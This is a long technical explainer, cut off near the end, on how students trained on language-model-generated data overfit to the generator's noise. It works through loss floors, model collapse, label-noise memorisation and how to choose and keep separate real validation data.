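# Overfitting to synthetic noise: when language-model-generated training data stops improving a model, and how validation results show it

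## What it means to overfit to generated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the generator. Generated examples are attractive where suitable human-written text is scarce or expensive to label, because they are cheap and a developer can always produce more. A student overfits to generated data when it keeps getting better at the generator's text after its performance on real text has stopped improving or started to get worse. This resembles ordinary overfitting, but the usual check for overfitting can miss it.

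The simplest use of generated data is as a labelled training set for a classifier. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *ZEROGEN*, picked a label at random, put it into a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", and had GPT2-XL (a language model with 1.5 billion parameters) complete the sentence. They used the completion as a training text and the label in the prompt as its label. They made 200,000 examples per task this way and trained much smaller student models on them. On IMDb, a standard set of film reviews, a student with 66 million parameters classified 84.3% of real reviews correctly. GPT2-XL reached 80.6% when prompted to classify the reviews directly, and the same student trained on 25,000 human-labelled reviews reached 87.2%. Nobody checks the labels in this procedure, so the generated text may not match the label in its prompt.

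Another use is fine-tuning, where a developer takes a model that already handles language well and trains it further on generated instructions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) treat this as established practice in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* and study pretraining instead, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. The common method there is rephrasing, in which the generator takes the content of an existing web page and rewrites it, for instance as clean encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers. Kang and colleagues also had their generator write textbook-style chapters from little more than a seed topic, so nearly all of the chapters' content came from the generator.

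### Measures of fit

Training works by pushing down a loss, a number that is large when the student's predictions are bad. The training loss is its average over the examples the student trains on. For both classifiers and language models the loss is usually cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct answer:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

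Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ are the student's parameters. For a language model, $y_i$ is the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the loss on an example is 0.69 if the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01.

Perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 30 means that the student's next-token predictions are about as uncertain as an even choice among 30 tokens. Bits per byte is the total cross-entropy of a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes, so it can be used to compare models that tokenize text differently. Accuracy is the share of examples a classifier gets right. It doesn't measure confidence, so a student's loss can rise for some time while its accuracy stays the same.

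An epoch is one pass over the training set. Held-out data are examples the developer keeps out of training and uses only to measure the student. A student trained on generated data can be measured on a real held-out set, which consists of human-written or naturally occurring examples, or on a generated held-out set, which comes from the same generator and prompts as the training data.

The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, defines overfitting as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution". Deep Learning with Python says that results on held-out data typically improve at first and then peak, even though the student keeps fitting its training set better. Changes that make overfitting harder are called regularisation. All of this normally assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which is false from the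 start when the training data are generated.

### Synthetic noise

Synthetic noise is anything in the generated samples that does not hold in real data. It comes in three kinds, and an invented film-review classifier can illustrate each:

- Wrong labels. The prompt asks for a negative review and the generator writes "I expected to be bored and came out grinning." The sentence goes into the training set as negative.
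- Off-task text. The prompt asks for a positive review and the generator writes "The Rialto reopens on Friday with new seats and a bigger car park." There is no opinion of a film in it, so neither label is right.
- Generator habits. Most of the generated negative reviews open with "Unfortunately", and most of the positive ones contain "a heartfelt journey". Each review is fine taken alone, with a correct label and a sensible opinion. But a student can score well by looking for those phrases, and human reviewers use them far less regularly.

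Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, identified wrong labels and off-task text as the two main faults in ZEROGEN-type data, with wrong labels much more common in their film reviews. Ye and colleagues reported that a classifier trained on human-labelled reviews agreed with 92.4% of the labels in the human set but only 82.5% of those in a generated set. Human raters, who also judged whether the text was on topic, scored the two sets at 0.92 and 0.81. So roughly one in ten generated reviews was bad, beyond the error in the human data or in the checking. Neither check would catch a pattern that the generator repeats across reviews, since both look at one review at a time.

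Detecting overfitting depends more on how regular the noise is than on what kind it is. If nothing in the text predicts that a label is wrong, the student can fit that label only by memorising the example. Memorising doesn't help on new samples from the same generator, so the ordinary check on held-out generated data reveals the overfitting. If the generator makes the same mistake every time it attempts sarcasm, or begins every complaint in the same way, the student can learn that pattern as a rule. The rule also works on held-out samples from that generator, so the check misses the problem.

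### Generalising to the wrong distribution

It helps to split the student's loss on real data into parts. Let $L_{\text{train}}$ be its loss on the training samples, $L_{\text{gen}}$ its expected loss on fresh samples from the generator, and $L_{\text{real}}$ its expected loss on real data. Then

$$L_{\text{real}} = L_{\text{train}} + (L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{train}}) + (L_{\text{real}} - L_{\text{gen}})$$

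Ordinary overfitting is growth in $L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{train}}$. A generated held-out set measures that difference, and a larger generated training set usually shrinks it. The remaining term, $L_{\text{real}} - L_{\text{gen}}$, exists because the data come from a generator, and adding more generated samples is not guaranteed to reduce it. A student that relies on "Unfortunately" can do as well on unseen generated reviews as on its training set, and so show no ordinary overfitting, but still fail on reviews that people wrote.

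The warning sign of overfitting is that $L_{\text{gen}}$ keeps falling after $L_{\text{real}}$ has flattened or started to rise. A large value of $L_{\text{real}} - L_{\text{gen}}$ does not by itself indicate overfitting, because human prose may be harder to predict than the generator's.

In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) studied the worst case for a classifier with two labels. They assumed that generated labels follow the same rule as real ones, so wrong labels play no part. They proved that if real examples fall where the generator produces nothing, a sufficiently flexible classifier can be almost optimal on generated data and almost as bad as possible on those real examples. Even unlimited generated data would not rule this out, because a classifier that fails on those examples can behave identically to a good one wherever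 the generator produces samples.

They then built such a classifier for images. Four image generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears from written captions, and the team trained a network on the generated images with correct labels and the real photographs with inverted labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues say that ordinary training, without deliberately inverted labels, would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 network designs on generated images alone, designs with higher error on generated images also tended to have higher error on real ones (the squared correlation reached 0.92 for the best of the generators). This supports using error on generated data to choose between designs, at least for images. It is weaker evidence about a single training run, because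 a correlation across finished networks doesn't show whether the two errors also move together during the last epochs of any one run.

Adding generated samples to a real training set does not remove the problem either. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026), which concerns simulated data for engineering systems, points out that training on the combined set generally minimises a biased estimate of the loss on real data. It concludes that evaluation on real data is needed to tell whether the generated samples help.

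### Two horizontal axes

When people say that a student "stopped improving with more training", they may mean that it made more passes over a fixed generated set, or that the developer generated more samples and trained a new student on the larger set. One run gives the whole curve against epochs, but each point on a curve against the number of samples needs its own run.

On the real held-out set, either curve can still be improving, or it can reach a plateau, where more training or more data brings no measurable gain. It can also have a turning point, after which results get worse. The shape of one curve is a poor guide to the shape of the other. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, a small student's accuracy on real reviews fell after a few epochs on a fixed generated set, yet larger generated sets gave better students. Accuracy was 62.4% with 10,000 generated reviews,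 71.3% with 100,000 and 78.3% with a million. Someone who saw only the epoch curve might have wrongly concluded that more generated data would not help.

The same series shows how easy it is to declare a plateau too early. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 points between 100,000 and 200,000 reviews, then rose by almost seven points between 200,000 and a million. However, Gao and colleagues trained this student for five epochs whatever the size of the set, so the student with a million reviews also processed a hundred times as many examples as the one with 10,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from longer training. Separating the effect of more data from that of more training requires holding one of them constant, which a fixed number of epochs does not do.

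*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives a fairly clean example of a plateau on the sample axis. The experiment mixed real documents with generated rephrases of them and raised the number of rephrases per document. Loss on real held-out text fell steadily and appeared to level off near 32 rephrases, at 3.41, which is 0.14 lower than training without rephrases. In perplexity, that is a drop from about 35 to about 30. Since 32 was also the highest number tested, the plateau is partly a judgement about where the curve was heading. Rephrases also make it harder to separate new samples from repeated passes, because the thirty-second version of a page counts as a new sample but adds little more content than another pass over the same page.

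Clear turning points on the sample axis are harder to find. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) comes close, in an experiment where students of different depths trained only on stories from a small generator. Deeper students had lower test loss when the generated set was small, but shallower students did better and overfitted less once it was large enough. This fits the idea that extra capacity eventually goes into learning the generator's peculiarities, but the result shows only that two loss curves cross, which can happen without either turning upward. The test stories also came from larger language models, so they were not a real held-out set in the strict sense.

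More generated text can also do harm by replacing real text. For a one-billion-parameter student, Kang and colleagues found that a mixture with one third textbook-style text overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mixture with two thirds stayed behind it. The mixtures differ in their synthetic fraction, the share of training tokens that a generator wrote. This fraction needs separate tracking because a developer with a fixed total budget must remove other text to add generated text.

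### One round of training and model collapse

The subject here is a single round, in which a fixed generator writes the data and a student model trains on them. The better-known worry is about repeated rounds, in which each model trains on the previous one's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process over such generations. In early collapse, the models lose the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

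The basic mechanism works even if the models have no flaws. Suppose some kind of sentence makes up one in $M$ of the original texts, and each generation trains on $M$ samples from the one before. The chance that a generation's samples contain no such sentence is $(1 - 1/M)^M$, or about 37% for large $M$. If the next model reproduces its training data exactly, it will never write that kind of sentence, and neither will any model after it. These losses accumulate over the generations, whereas a student trained in a single round is exposed to them only once.

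Training on generated text does not necessarily lead to collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and traces collapse to contamination from unstable sources. In that analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided that the other model draws only on stable sources. A fixed generator is stable in this sense because it does not change in response to its student, though the student can still inherit every fault the generator has.

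Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term. Some apply only after many generations of models, such as a loss on real data that grows without limit. Others can apply after one round, such as any increase in that loss compared with training on real data alone. *Strong Model Collapse* uses the term for a single round, so its title doesn't imply that it studied a chain of models.

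Kang and colleagues tested predictions from the collapse literature on single-round pretraining, using student models of up to three billion parameters. Rephrased web pages caused no degradation at the scales they examined, but textbook-style generated text raised the loss on many kinds of real text, most of all when the training budget was small.

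## Why adding generated data can stop helping

A generator's distribution differs from the real one, so a student model that learns the generator's distribution perfectly will still have extra error on real data, however many samples it trains on. This mismatch makes performance on real data plateau. Training sets are also finite, and a student that passes over the same samples many times eventually memorizes them, including their errors. This can make its performance on real data start to get worse.

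### The floor under the loss on real data

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an outcome in real data, $q(x)$ its probability under the generator, and $s(x)$ the probability the student gives it. An outcome can be a token, a label or a whole document. The student's expected loss on real data splits into two terms:

$$L_{\text{real}} = -\sum_x p(x)\ln s(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|s)$$

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\|s) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{s(x)}$$

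The entropy $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the real data, which even a perfect student can't remove. The KL divergence is the extra loss from the student's wrong probabilities. It is zero if $s$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. *Universality of the $\pi^2/6$ Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) uses the same split to track how far chains of models drift from the true distribution.

On generated data the loss is $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|s)$. A student with unlimited fresh samples, and enough flexibility to represent any distribution, minimises this by setting $s = q$. Its loss on real data is then

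$$L_{\text{real}} = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

The number of samples appears nowhere in this expression, so more samples from $q$ can't lower it.

This example has four outcomes. The last column gives each outcome's contribution to the divergence in nats, the unit of loss when using natural logarithms.

| Outcome | Real $p$ | Generated $q$ | $p\ln(p/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.091 |
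| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.077 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.080 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.066 |

The entropy of $p$ is 1.142 nats, so the student's loss on real data ends at 1.208, a perplexity of 3.35 when the best possible is 3.13. Its loss on generated data is only 0.930. Most of the gap between the two losses is harmless, because real data are less predictable than generated data. Only 0.066 of it comes from the student having learned the wrong distribution.

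The loss comes from the rare outcomes, C and D, which make up a fifth of the real data. Together they add 0.157 nats, and the extra probability on A offsets 0.091 of that. D adds more loss than C relative to its share of the data. Correcting D alone, by moving 0.04 of the generator's probability from A to D, would lower the floor to 0.020. Correcting C alone would take a larger move, 0.06, and leave the floor at 0.042. Loss of variety in the generator matters so much here because the student's loss on real data would be infinite if the generator never produced D.

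Accuracy would miss all of this. A student that names the likeliest outcome answers A under either distribution and is right half the time.

Suppose instead that the student trains on an equal mixture of $p$ and $q$, which is (0.55, 0.30, 0.12, 0.03). The floor drops to 0.011 nats, about a sixth of its previous value, although the mixture only halves each discrepancy. Halving a small discrepancy cuts its effect to roughly a quarter, and the reduction is greater for D, which had by far the largest relative error. The calculation assumes unlimited real data, which a developer who needs a generator doesn't have.

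For a student that predicts a label or a next token from an input, the same algebra applies to each input, and the results are averaged over real inputs. So a generator that writes too many reviews of thrillers, but labels every review correctly, imposes no error floor on a sufficiently flexible classifier. Odunlami and colleagues proved a version of this. If labels follow the same rule in both distributions, and no kind of example is more than a fixed number of times as common in real data as in generated data, error on real data falls with more generated samples much as it would in ordinary learning. Their negative result, described earlier, concerns real inputs that the generator never produces.

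### How soon the returns shrink

With a finite number of samples $n$, the student also has sampling error. If it simply counts outcomes, this error adds about $3.75/n$ nats to the loss on real data in the four-outcome example. At 10,000 generated samples that is roughly 0.0004 nats, less than a hundredth of the floor, so a million more samples would barely help. A student that counted just fifty real samples, adding one to each count to avoid zeros, would average about 0.025 nats above the entropy, which is better than a student trained on any number of generated samples. Language has vastly more than four outcomes and needs correspondingly more real samples, but adding real samples still reduces sampling error, while adding generated samples doesn't remove the generator's own error.

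Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Generating More Help?*, measured the returns with the source held fixed. They took about 1,800 mathematics and 2,000 physics questions, had a generator answer each one repeatedly until they had 32 correct answers, and fine-tuned students on between 1 and 32 answers per question. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the generator, one student's mathematics accuracy was still rising at the end, from 39.8% with 16 answers to 42.4% with 32. With the weaker Qwen2.5-72B, another student scored 34.1% and then 34.0%. Wrong final answers can't explain the flattening, since the procedure discarded them. (More answers also meant more training steps.)

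Their explanation again turns on rare content. Suppose a useful step of reasoning appears in a fraction $u$ of the generator's answers. The chance that it is missing from $r$ answers is $(1-u)^r$. A step with $u = 0.5$ is almost certain to turn up within eight answers, while one with $u = 0.01$ is still missing 72% of the time after 32. If these fractions follow a power law, accuracy approaches a ceiling set by the questions and the generator:

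$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

Curves of this form, fitted to runs with up to 16 answers per question, predicted accuracy with 32 answers for every pair of generator and student. At large budgets, adding new real questions helped more than adding answers to existing ones. For the same number of training examples, questions that the generator made up from existing ones did worse than more sampled answers.

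A plateau can also be temporary if the training set contains some real data. The theory in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) ranks pieces of knowledge by frequency, with the $i$-th having probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, and assumes that generated data contain nothing beyond rank $k$. If a share $\pi$ of the mixture is real, the test error flattens at about $k^\beta$ samples and starts falling again at about $k^\beta/\pi$. Between those points, the model has learned nearly everything the generated data can teach it, but has seen too few real samples to learn the next item. For $k = 1{,}000$, $\beta = 1.5$ and 10% real data, the plateau runs from about 32,000 samples to about 316,000. A developer who stopped at 100,000 could mistake it for a permanent one.

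### Learning patterns first and samples later

So far, we have assumed that every training sample is newly generated. When the student makes many passes over a fixed set, it learns to match those samples instead of $q$. A set of 100 samples from the example's generator may well contain no D, and a student that fitted the set exactly would give D zero probability. Networks trained in the usual way take a while to fit their training set that closely, and what they learn before then makes a large difference.

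The standard account comes from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the examples in two image datasets. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks fitted their training sets well, then fell as they fitted the random labels. The researchers concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples, then memorise individual examples.

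Cross-entropy loss makes it plausible that the student learns correct labels first and fits wrong ones later. Each example pushes up the score of its given label with a strength of one minus the probability the student already assigns to that label. At the start, all examples push about equally hard, but the correct ones mostly agree with one another, while random errors push in many directions and largely cancel. Later, a correct label that the student predicts with probability 0.99 pushes with strength 0.01, while a wrong label at probability 0.01 pushes with strength 0.99. At these probabilities, if a tenth of the labels are wrong, their total push is eleven times that of the correct ones.

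Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, give a recent measurement on handwritten digits. With 40% of the training labels wrong:

- Accuracy on the test digits peaked at 96.5%, around epoch 5. At that point the network gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images, although it had never seen their true labels.
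- It had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels by epoch 12 and half by epoch 20.
- At epoch 200 it reproduced 98% of them, and test accuracy was down to 65.9%.

The turning point therefore came before most of the memorising. With 20% wrong labels, the fall was smaller, from 97.3% to 85.5%. On held-out images with freshly drawn wrong labels, the network's predictions gave almost no information about those labels beyond what the true digit gave. This fits the earlier point that an ordinary held-out set exposes memorised random errors.

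Wrong labels can also make fine-tuned language models less accurate. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), flipping 40% of the labels in a sentiment task cut accuracy from 91.3% to 75.5% for GPT-2 and from 94.4% to 57.7% for a small Qwen2 model. Typing and grammar errors in the input texts changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Those errors were unrelated to the label, though, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a generator's habits, which may well correlate with the label.

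Later work has weakened the 2017 account in several ways. Memorising errors doesn't always hurt a model's accuracy on new problems. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition with 5% wrong sums. By step 4,000 the model gave the true answer on nearly all the mislabelled problems. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers from its training data. It still finished with near-perfect accuracy on new problems. Its middle layers still computed the correct sum for many of the memorised problems, but a later layer overrode it. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to break down at higher noise rates. They also point out that the order is reversed in grokking, where a network generalises only long after it has memorised its training set.

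At the very start of training, networks can also fit wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, found this in networks learning modular arithmetic and in a digit classifier when every update used the whole training set. They also found that, among networks large enough to fit every label, larger ones generalised better despite the noise. This second finding probably matters more to developers, because they normally update on small batches.

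*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that most of the mechanism language models use to memorise passages of text forms early in training, and that later steps mainly refine and maintain it. The paper does not establish whether the same is true for wrong labels.

It seems reasonable to expect a classifier trained for many epochs on noisy labels to learn general patterns first and memorise the noise later, but much less safe to expect the same of pretraining. The size of the training set also affects the timing. Arpit and colleagues found that adding examples increased the time needed to fit noise much more than the time needed to fit real data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports something similar for image generators, where a larger training set lengthens the time between producing good new images and memorising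 the training images.

Experiments with random labels don't include the patterns that a generator repeats across samples. Because many samples share these patterns, the student model can learn them early in training, before it starts memorising individual examples. Stopping before memorisation therefore protects against scattered wrong labels but does little to prevent the student from learning the generator's patterns.

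### Sampling error in a chain of models

Finite samples alone can make a chain of models lose rare content. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect in a simple statistical model in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*. For a fixed context, each model estimates the next-token probabilities by counting its training samples. In the fully synthetic setting, every model after the first trains only on $n$ samples from its predecessor. In the partly synthetic setting, it trains on the $N$ original real samples plus $n$ from its predecessor. Each model's probabilities equal the true ones on average over random samples, so there is no built-in gap like the one between $p$ and $q$ above.

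To follow the loss of variety, Seddik and colleagues take the expected sum of squared probabilities, $S_m$ after $m$ models, which reaches 1 when a single token has all the probability. In the fully synthetic setting

$$S_m = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^m (1 - S_0)$$

For the four-outcome distribution, $S_0$ is 0.365. With $n = 100$, it rises to 0.378 after two models (the generator and student of a single round) and to 0.768 after a hundred. Eventually one token has all the probability, and a token with a true probability of 5% has a 5% chance of being that token. This mechanism is slow, so one round has little effect unless there are very few samples per context.

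If the real samples are kept in the training data, the expected drift from the first model has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of generations. This bound guarantees a small drift only when there are exponentially fewer generated samples than real ones, but larger amounts of generated data may well be safe.

Seddik and colleagues then tried both settings with an eight-layer GPT-2-type model that predicted Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Validation loss over the generations showed overfitting only in the fully synthetic chain. However, the "real" distribution was itself a trained model with the same architecture as its successors. This isolates sampling error well but removes most of the mismatch between human text and a generator, so the experiment can't show how high the floor would be in practice.

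### Where the floor does not apply

The derivation assumes that the student ends up at $q$, but a student that stops before reaching $q$ can do better on real data. Suppose the student in the four-outcome example starts from uniform guessing and moves in a straight line towards $q$. Four fifths of the way along, its loss on real data is only 0.005 nats above the entropy. Moving the rest of the way to $q$ lowers its loss on generated data by another 0.040 nats but raises its loss on real data by 0.061. This turning point occurs without repeated samples or memorisation, because the starting guess is flatter than the real distribution and the generator is sharper. Real training doesn't follow a straight line, so the example shows only that such a turning point is possible.

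Rephrases weaken a different assumption, that the samples carry nothing except what the generator knows. If a generator rewrites real documents $d$ with probabilities $g(x|d)$, the student trains on

$$q(x) = \sum_d p(d)\,g(x|d)$$

Facts in the source documents pass into the training data even if the generator didn't know them, and adding source documents changes $q$ itself. Rephrases can also help without adding new facts. In preliminary experiments that *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reproduces, models with three and eight billion parameters got better at answering questions about a small set of documents by training on rephrases from a generator of their own size. The loss of a student that has seen little real text is still far above the entropy, and restating that text can help the student learn more from it.

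Filtering also changes the distribution the student trains on. If a filter keeps each sample $x$ with probability $a(x)$, that distribution becomes proportional to $q(x)a(x)$. In the example, keeping A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.17, 0.20, 0.33 and 1 would restore $p$ almost exactly but discard 80% of the samples. In practice nobody knows the right probabilities, and no filter can restore an outcome that the generator never produces.

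Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, tested filtering on a small model that computed the eigenvalues of matrices. They trained a generator on 200,000 correct examples and then a student on ten million of the generator's answers. Despite fifty times as much data, the student did worse than the generator. When they kept only answers within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. In a simulated classification task with a weak filter, they got better results from around 10,000 selected samples than from larger sets. The point at which more data starts to hurt is clearer here than in most experiments.

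Finally, a student's biases can correct some of the generator's errors. Suppose the generator mislabels 30% of reviews at random, and the student is too simple to treat near-identical reviews differently. With enough samples, the student learns that the correct label is the more common one and picks it every time. Its cross-entropy still has a floor because it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.7, but its accuracy can reach 100%. Feng and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers with unlimited data, where unfiltered training gives perfect accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Above one half, the student learns the exact opposite of the truth. Some students do outperform their generators, and *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) lists early stopping and differences between the two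 models' features among the proposed explanations. These biases help most when errors are scattered, and do little against a consistent mistake such as the mislabelled sarcasm described earlier.

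## Choosing validation data that can show the problem

Only real held-out data can show directly that a student has stopped improving on real text, because a generated held-out set contains the same generator-specific patterns as the training data. A flat curve on real data has several possible causes, and the generated set can help distinguish them. If the loss on generated data is still falling, the student is still learning the generator's patterns. If that loss has also flattened or started to rise, the student may have learned what it can, or it may be memorising. The developer should measure both sets with the same metric at the same checkpoints (copies of the student saved at different points in training) and compare the curves' directions, not their levels.

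*Towards Generalizable Mapping of Hedges and Linear Woody Features from Earth Observation* (Hoeser, Huber-García and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from imaging. To map hedges in Germany, the team trained a network to separate hedges and tree lines from other woody vegetation. A program drew all 55,900 training scenes from random lines and patches, and the team kept a fifth of them for validation. They tracked F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the network misses hedges or marks things that aren't hedges. In early runs F1 levelled off while the loss kept falling, which they took to mean that the network was fitting the synthetic scenes more closely with no useful gain. They therefore used F1 to decide when to stop training, which ended after about six epochs with a validation F1 of 0.995.

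Results on real sites were more mixed than the score of 0.995 suggested. With its best inputs, the network mostly matched or beat an existing national map, but in Bavaria it did worse than a model trained on real aerial photographs. The Bavarian model also had sharper images, so synthetic training may not explain the whole gap. The team didn't test the network on real sites during training, so it's unclear whether six epochs was too many or too few.

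### Keeping held-out data separate

One real document can turn into dozens of rephrases, so a random split of the finished dataset will put versions of the same document in both the training and validation sets. The developer should split the real documents first and generate training data only from those in the training set. Every rephrase, translation or set of questions should carry the identifier of its source document and stay in the same set as that document.

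In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) measured how often a random split puts versions of the same post in both the training and test sets. Of their 262,276 posts about mental health, 113,081 were copies altered by swapping synonyms and deleting words. After a random split, 50.2% of test posts shared a source with a training post. A standard near-duplicate filter removed 29.1% of the test posts, but 30.0% of those it kept still shared a source with the training set. The smallest class had 34,500 altered copies of only 500 originals. F1 on that class was close to 1 with a random split and between 0.62 and 0.77 with a split by source, although the test set for the split by source had only 75 posts in the class.

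Language models usually change more of the wording than synonym swaps do, so a filter that compares wording would probably miss even more of their rephrases. Boulila and colleagues also had to infer the source of each copy from its similarity to the originals because the dataset didn't include it, although recording the source when generating each copy takes almost no extra work.

Somebody also has to read the record. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda. A field in the log for one evaluation split showed from the start that every row used a phrase that also appeared in training, but nobody read it. People read two other fields, which both correctly showed zero.

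Changing a dataset can change its random split and move old training rows into the validation set. In *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), new label wordings for one task used extra random numbers, which changed the random split of every later task. As a result, 90.3% of one task's new validation rows had been in the previous version's training data, so comparing the two versions on those rows was meaningless. Giving each task its own random seed fixed the problem. Saving a list of held-out document identifiers would also work.

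Validation items must also stay out of the generator's input, including seed examples and any examples in the prompt. A developer can easily break this rule by accident by reading the student's validation errors and asking the generator for more cases like them. This amounts to training on the validation set, so the developer then needs fresh real items to measure the result.

Even a careful split needs an overlap check, partly because the generator may have been trained on public datasets. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports many near-duplicates between generated samples and the human datasets used for comparison. A useful measure is containment, the share of a held-out document's five-word sequences that occur anywhere in the training data. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, applied this measure after removing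 duplicates and found that 51 of 2,944 held-out documents were still at least 90% contained in the training set, sometimes because two libraries had scanned the same book. It then moved every held-out document with containment of 50% or more to the training set and repeated the check until none remained. The check catches copied wording but not thorough rephrasing, so it can't replace source identifiers.

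Finally, some real data should stay untouched until every decision is final. Each checkpoint, generator or synthetic fraction chosen using validation scores is fitted a little to the validation set. Boulila and colleagues trained twelve models, and the one with the best validation score reached a macro-F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores) of 0.823 on the test set. Another reached 0.838, but nothing in the validation data identified it, so it would have been a mistake to report that score as the expected result of picking one model.

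### What to measure

| Measure on real data | Good for | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the original distribution | Small changes, without any labels | Harm to a small domain; ability to do a task |
| Loss by domain | Finding which kinds of text got worse | Small changes in domains with few documents |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | Cheap comparison of students | Errors that appear only when the student writes its own answer |
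| Free-form generation | Behaviour close to actual use | Small changes, because sampling and grading add noise |
| Rare-case and adversarial subsets | Shortcuts and lost rare content | Any failure that nobody thought to include |

For pretraining, loss on real held-out text is the natural first choice, but the average can hide worse results on one kind of text. Suppose legal text makes up 2% of the held-out tokens. If the loss on it rises by 0.5 while the loss on everything else falls by 0.02, the overall loss still falls by about 0.01. A lower loss also doesn't always mean better task performance. *MisSynth* (2025) compared four generators as sources of fine-tuning data for a classifier of logical fallacies. Fine-tuning on one generator's data gave the lowest validation loss, 0.058, and an F1 of 0.653, while another's gave a loss of 0.063 and an F1 of 0.705.

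Multiple-choice tests can hide differences between students, and can also produce gains that have little to do with knowledge. If the generator writes questions with four lettered options, the student gets practice at picking a letter. A student trained on plain web text may know just as much but score lower because the layout is unfamiliar. The gain is useful if people will use the student in that format. To check whether the gain reflects more than familiarity with the format, the developer can ask the same questions in a different format, or first give both students a few real examples of the layout. The label-wording experiment had a similar problem. Some validation rows used option wordings that only the newer model had trained on, so the older model's score on those rows measured its robustness to unfamiliar wording rather than its accuracy.

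A student model that writes free-form answers can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores. If the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. In that case, more answers can't cut the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour being tested. If a language model grades the answers, a model other than the generator is preferable, because the generator may favour the style that the student learned from it.

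Adversarial subsets target a specific shortcut. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) studied the task of predicting whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on MultiNLI, a general dataset for this task, tend to predict that the second sentence follows whenever it reuses words from the first. HANS is a test set built to make such shortcuts fail. Zhang and Pavlick expected generated data to strengthen the shortcut, raising accuracy on MultiNLI and lowering it on HANS.

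They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B as the generator and others as students. The students trained first on between zero and about 392,000 real examples, then on up to 73,080 generated ones. This further training clearly produced the expected pattern for only one of the six starting points. The shortcut was barely stronger in the generated data. By their counts, when the second sentence reused only words from the first, it followed from the first in 90% of the real examples and 92% of the generated ones. When they picked only generated examples that obeyed the shortcut, accuracy on the HANS cases that contradict it dropped towards zero.

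This is evidence that generated data don't always make a student less robust. But in most settings, extra real data gave better HANS results than the same amount of generated data, while on MultiNLI the two were about equal given enough examples. A developer who looked only at MultiNLI would have missed the difference. The experiment covers one task and one family of shortcuts, and its generator had trained on the real dataset, which probably kept the generated data closer to real data than usual.

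### How many items

For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

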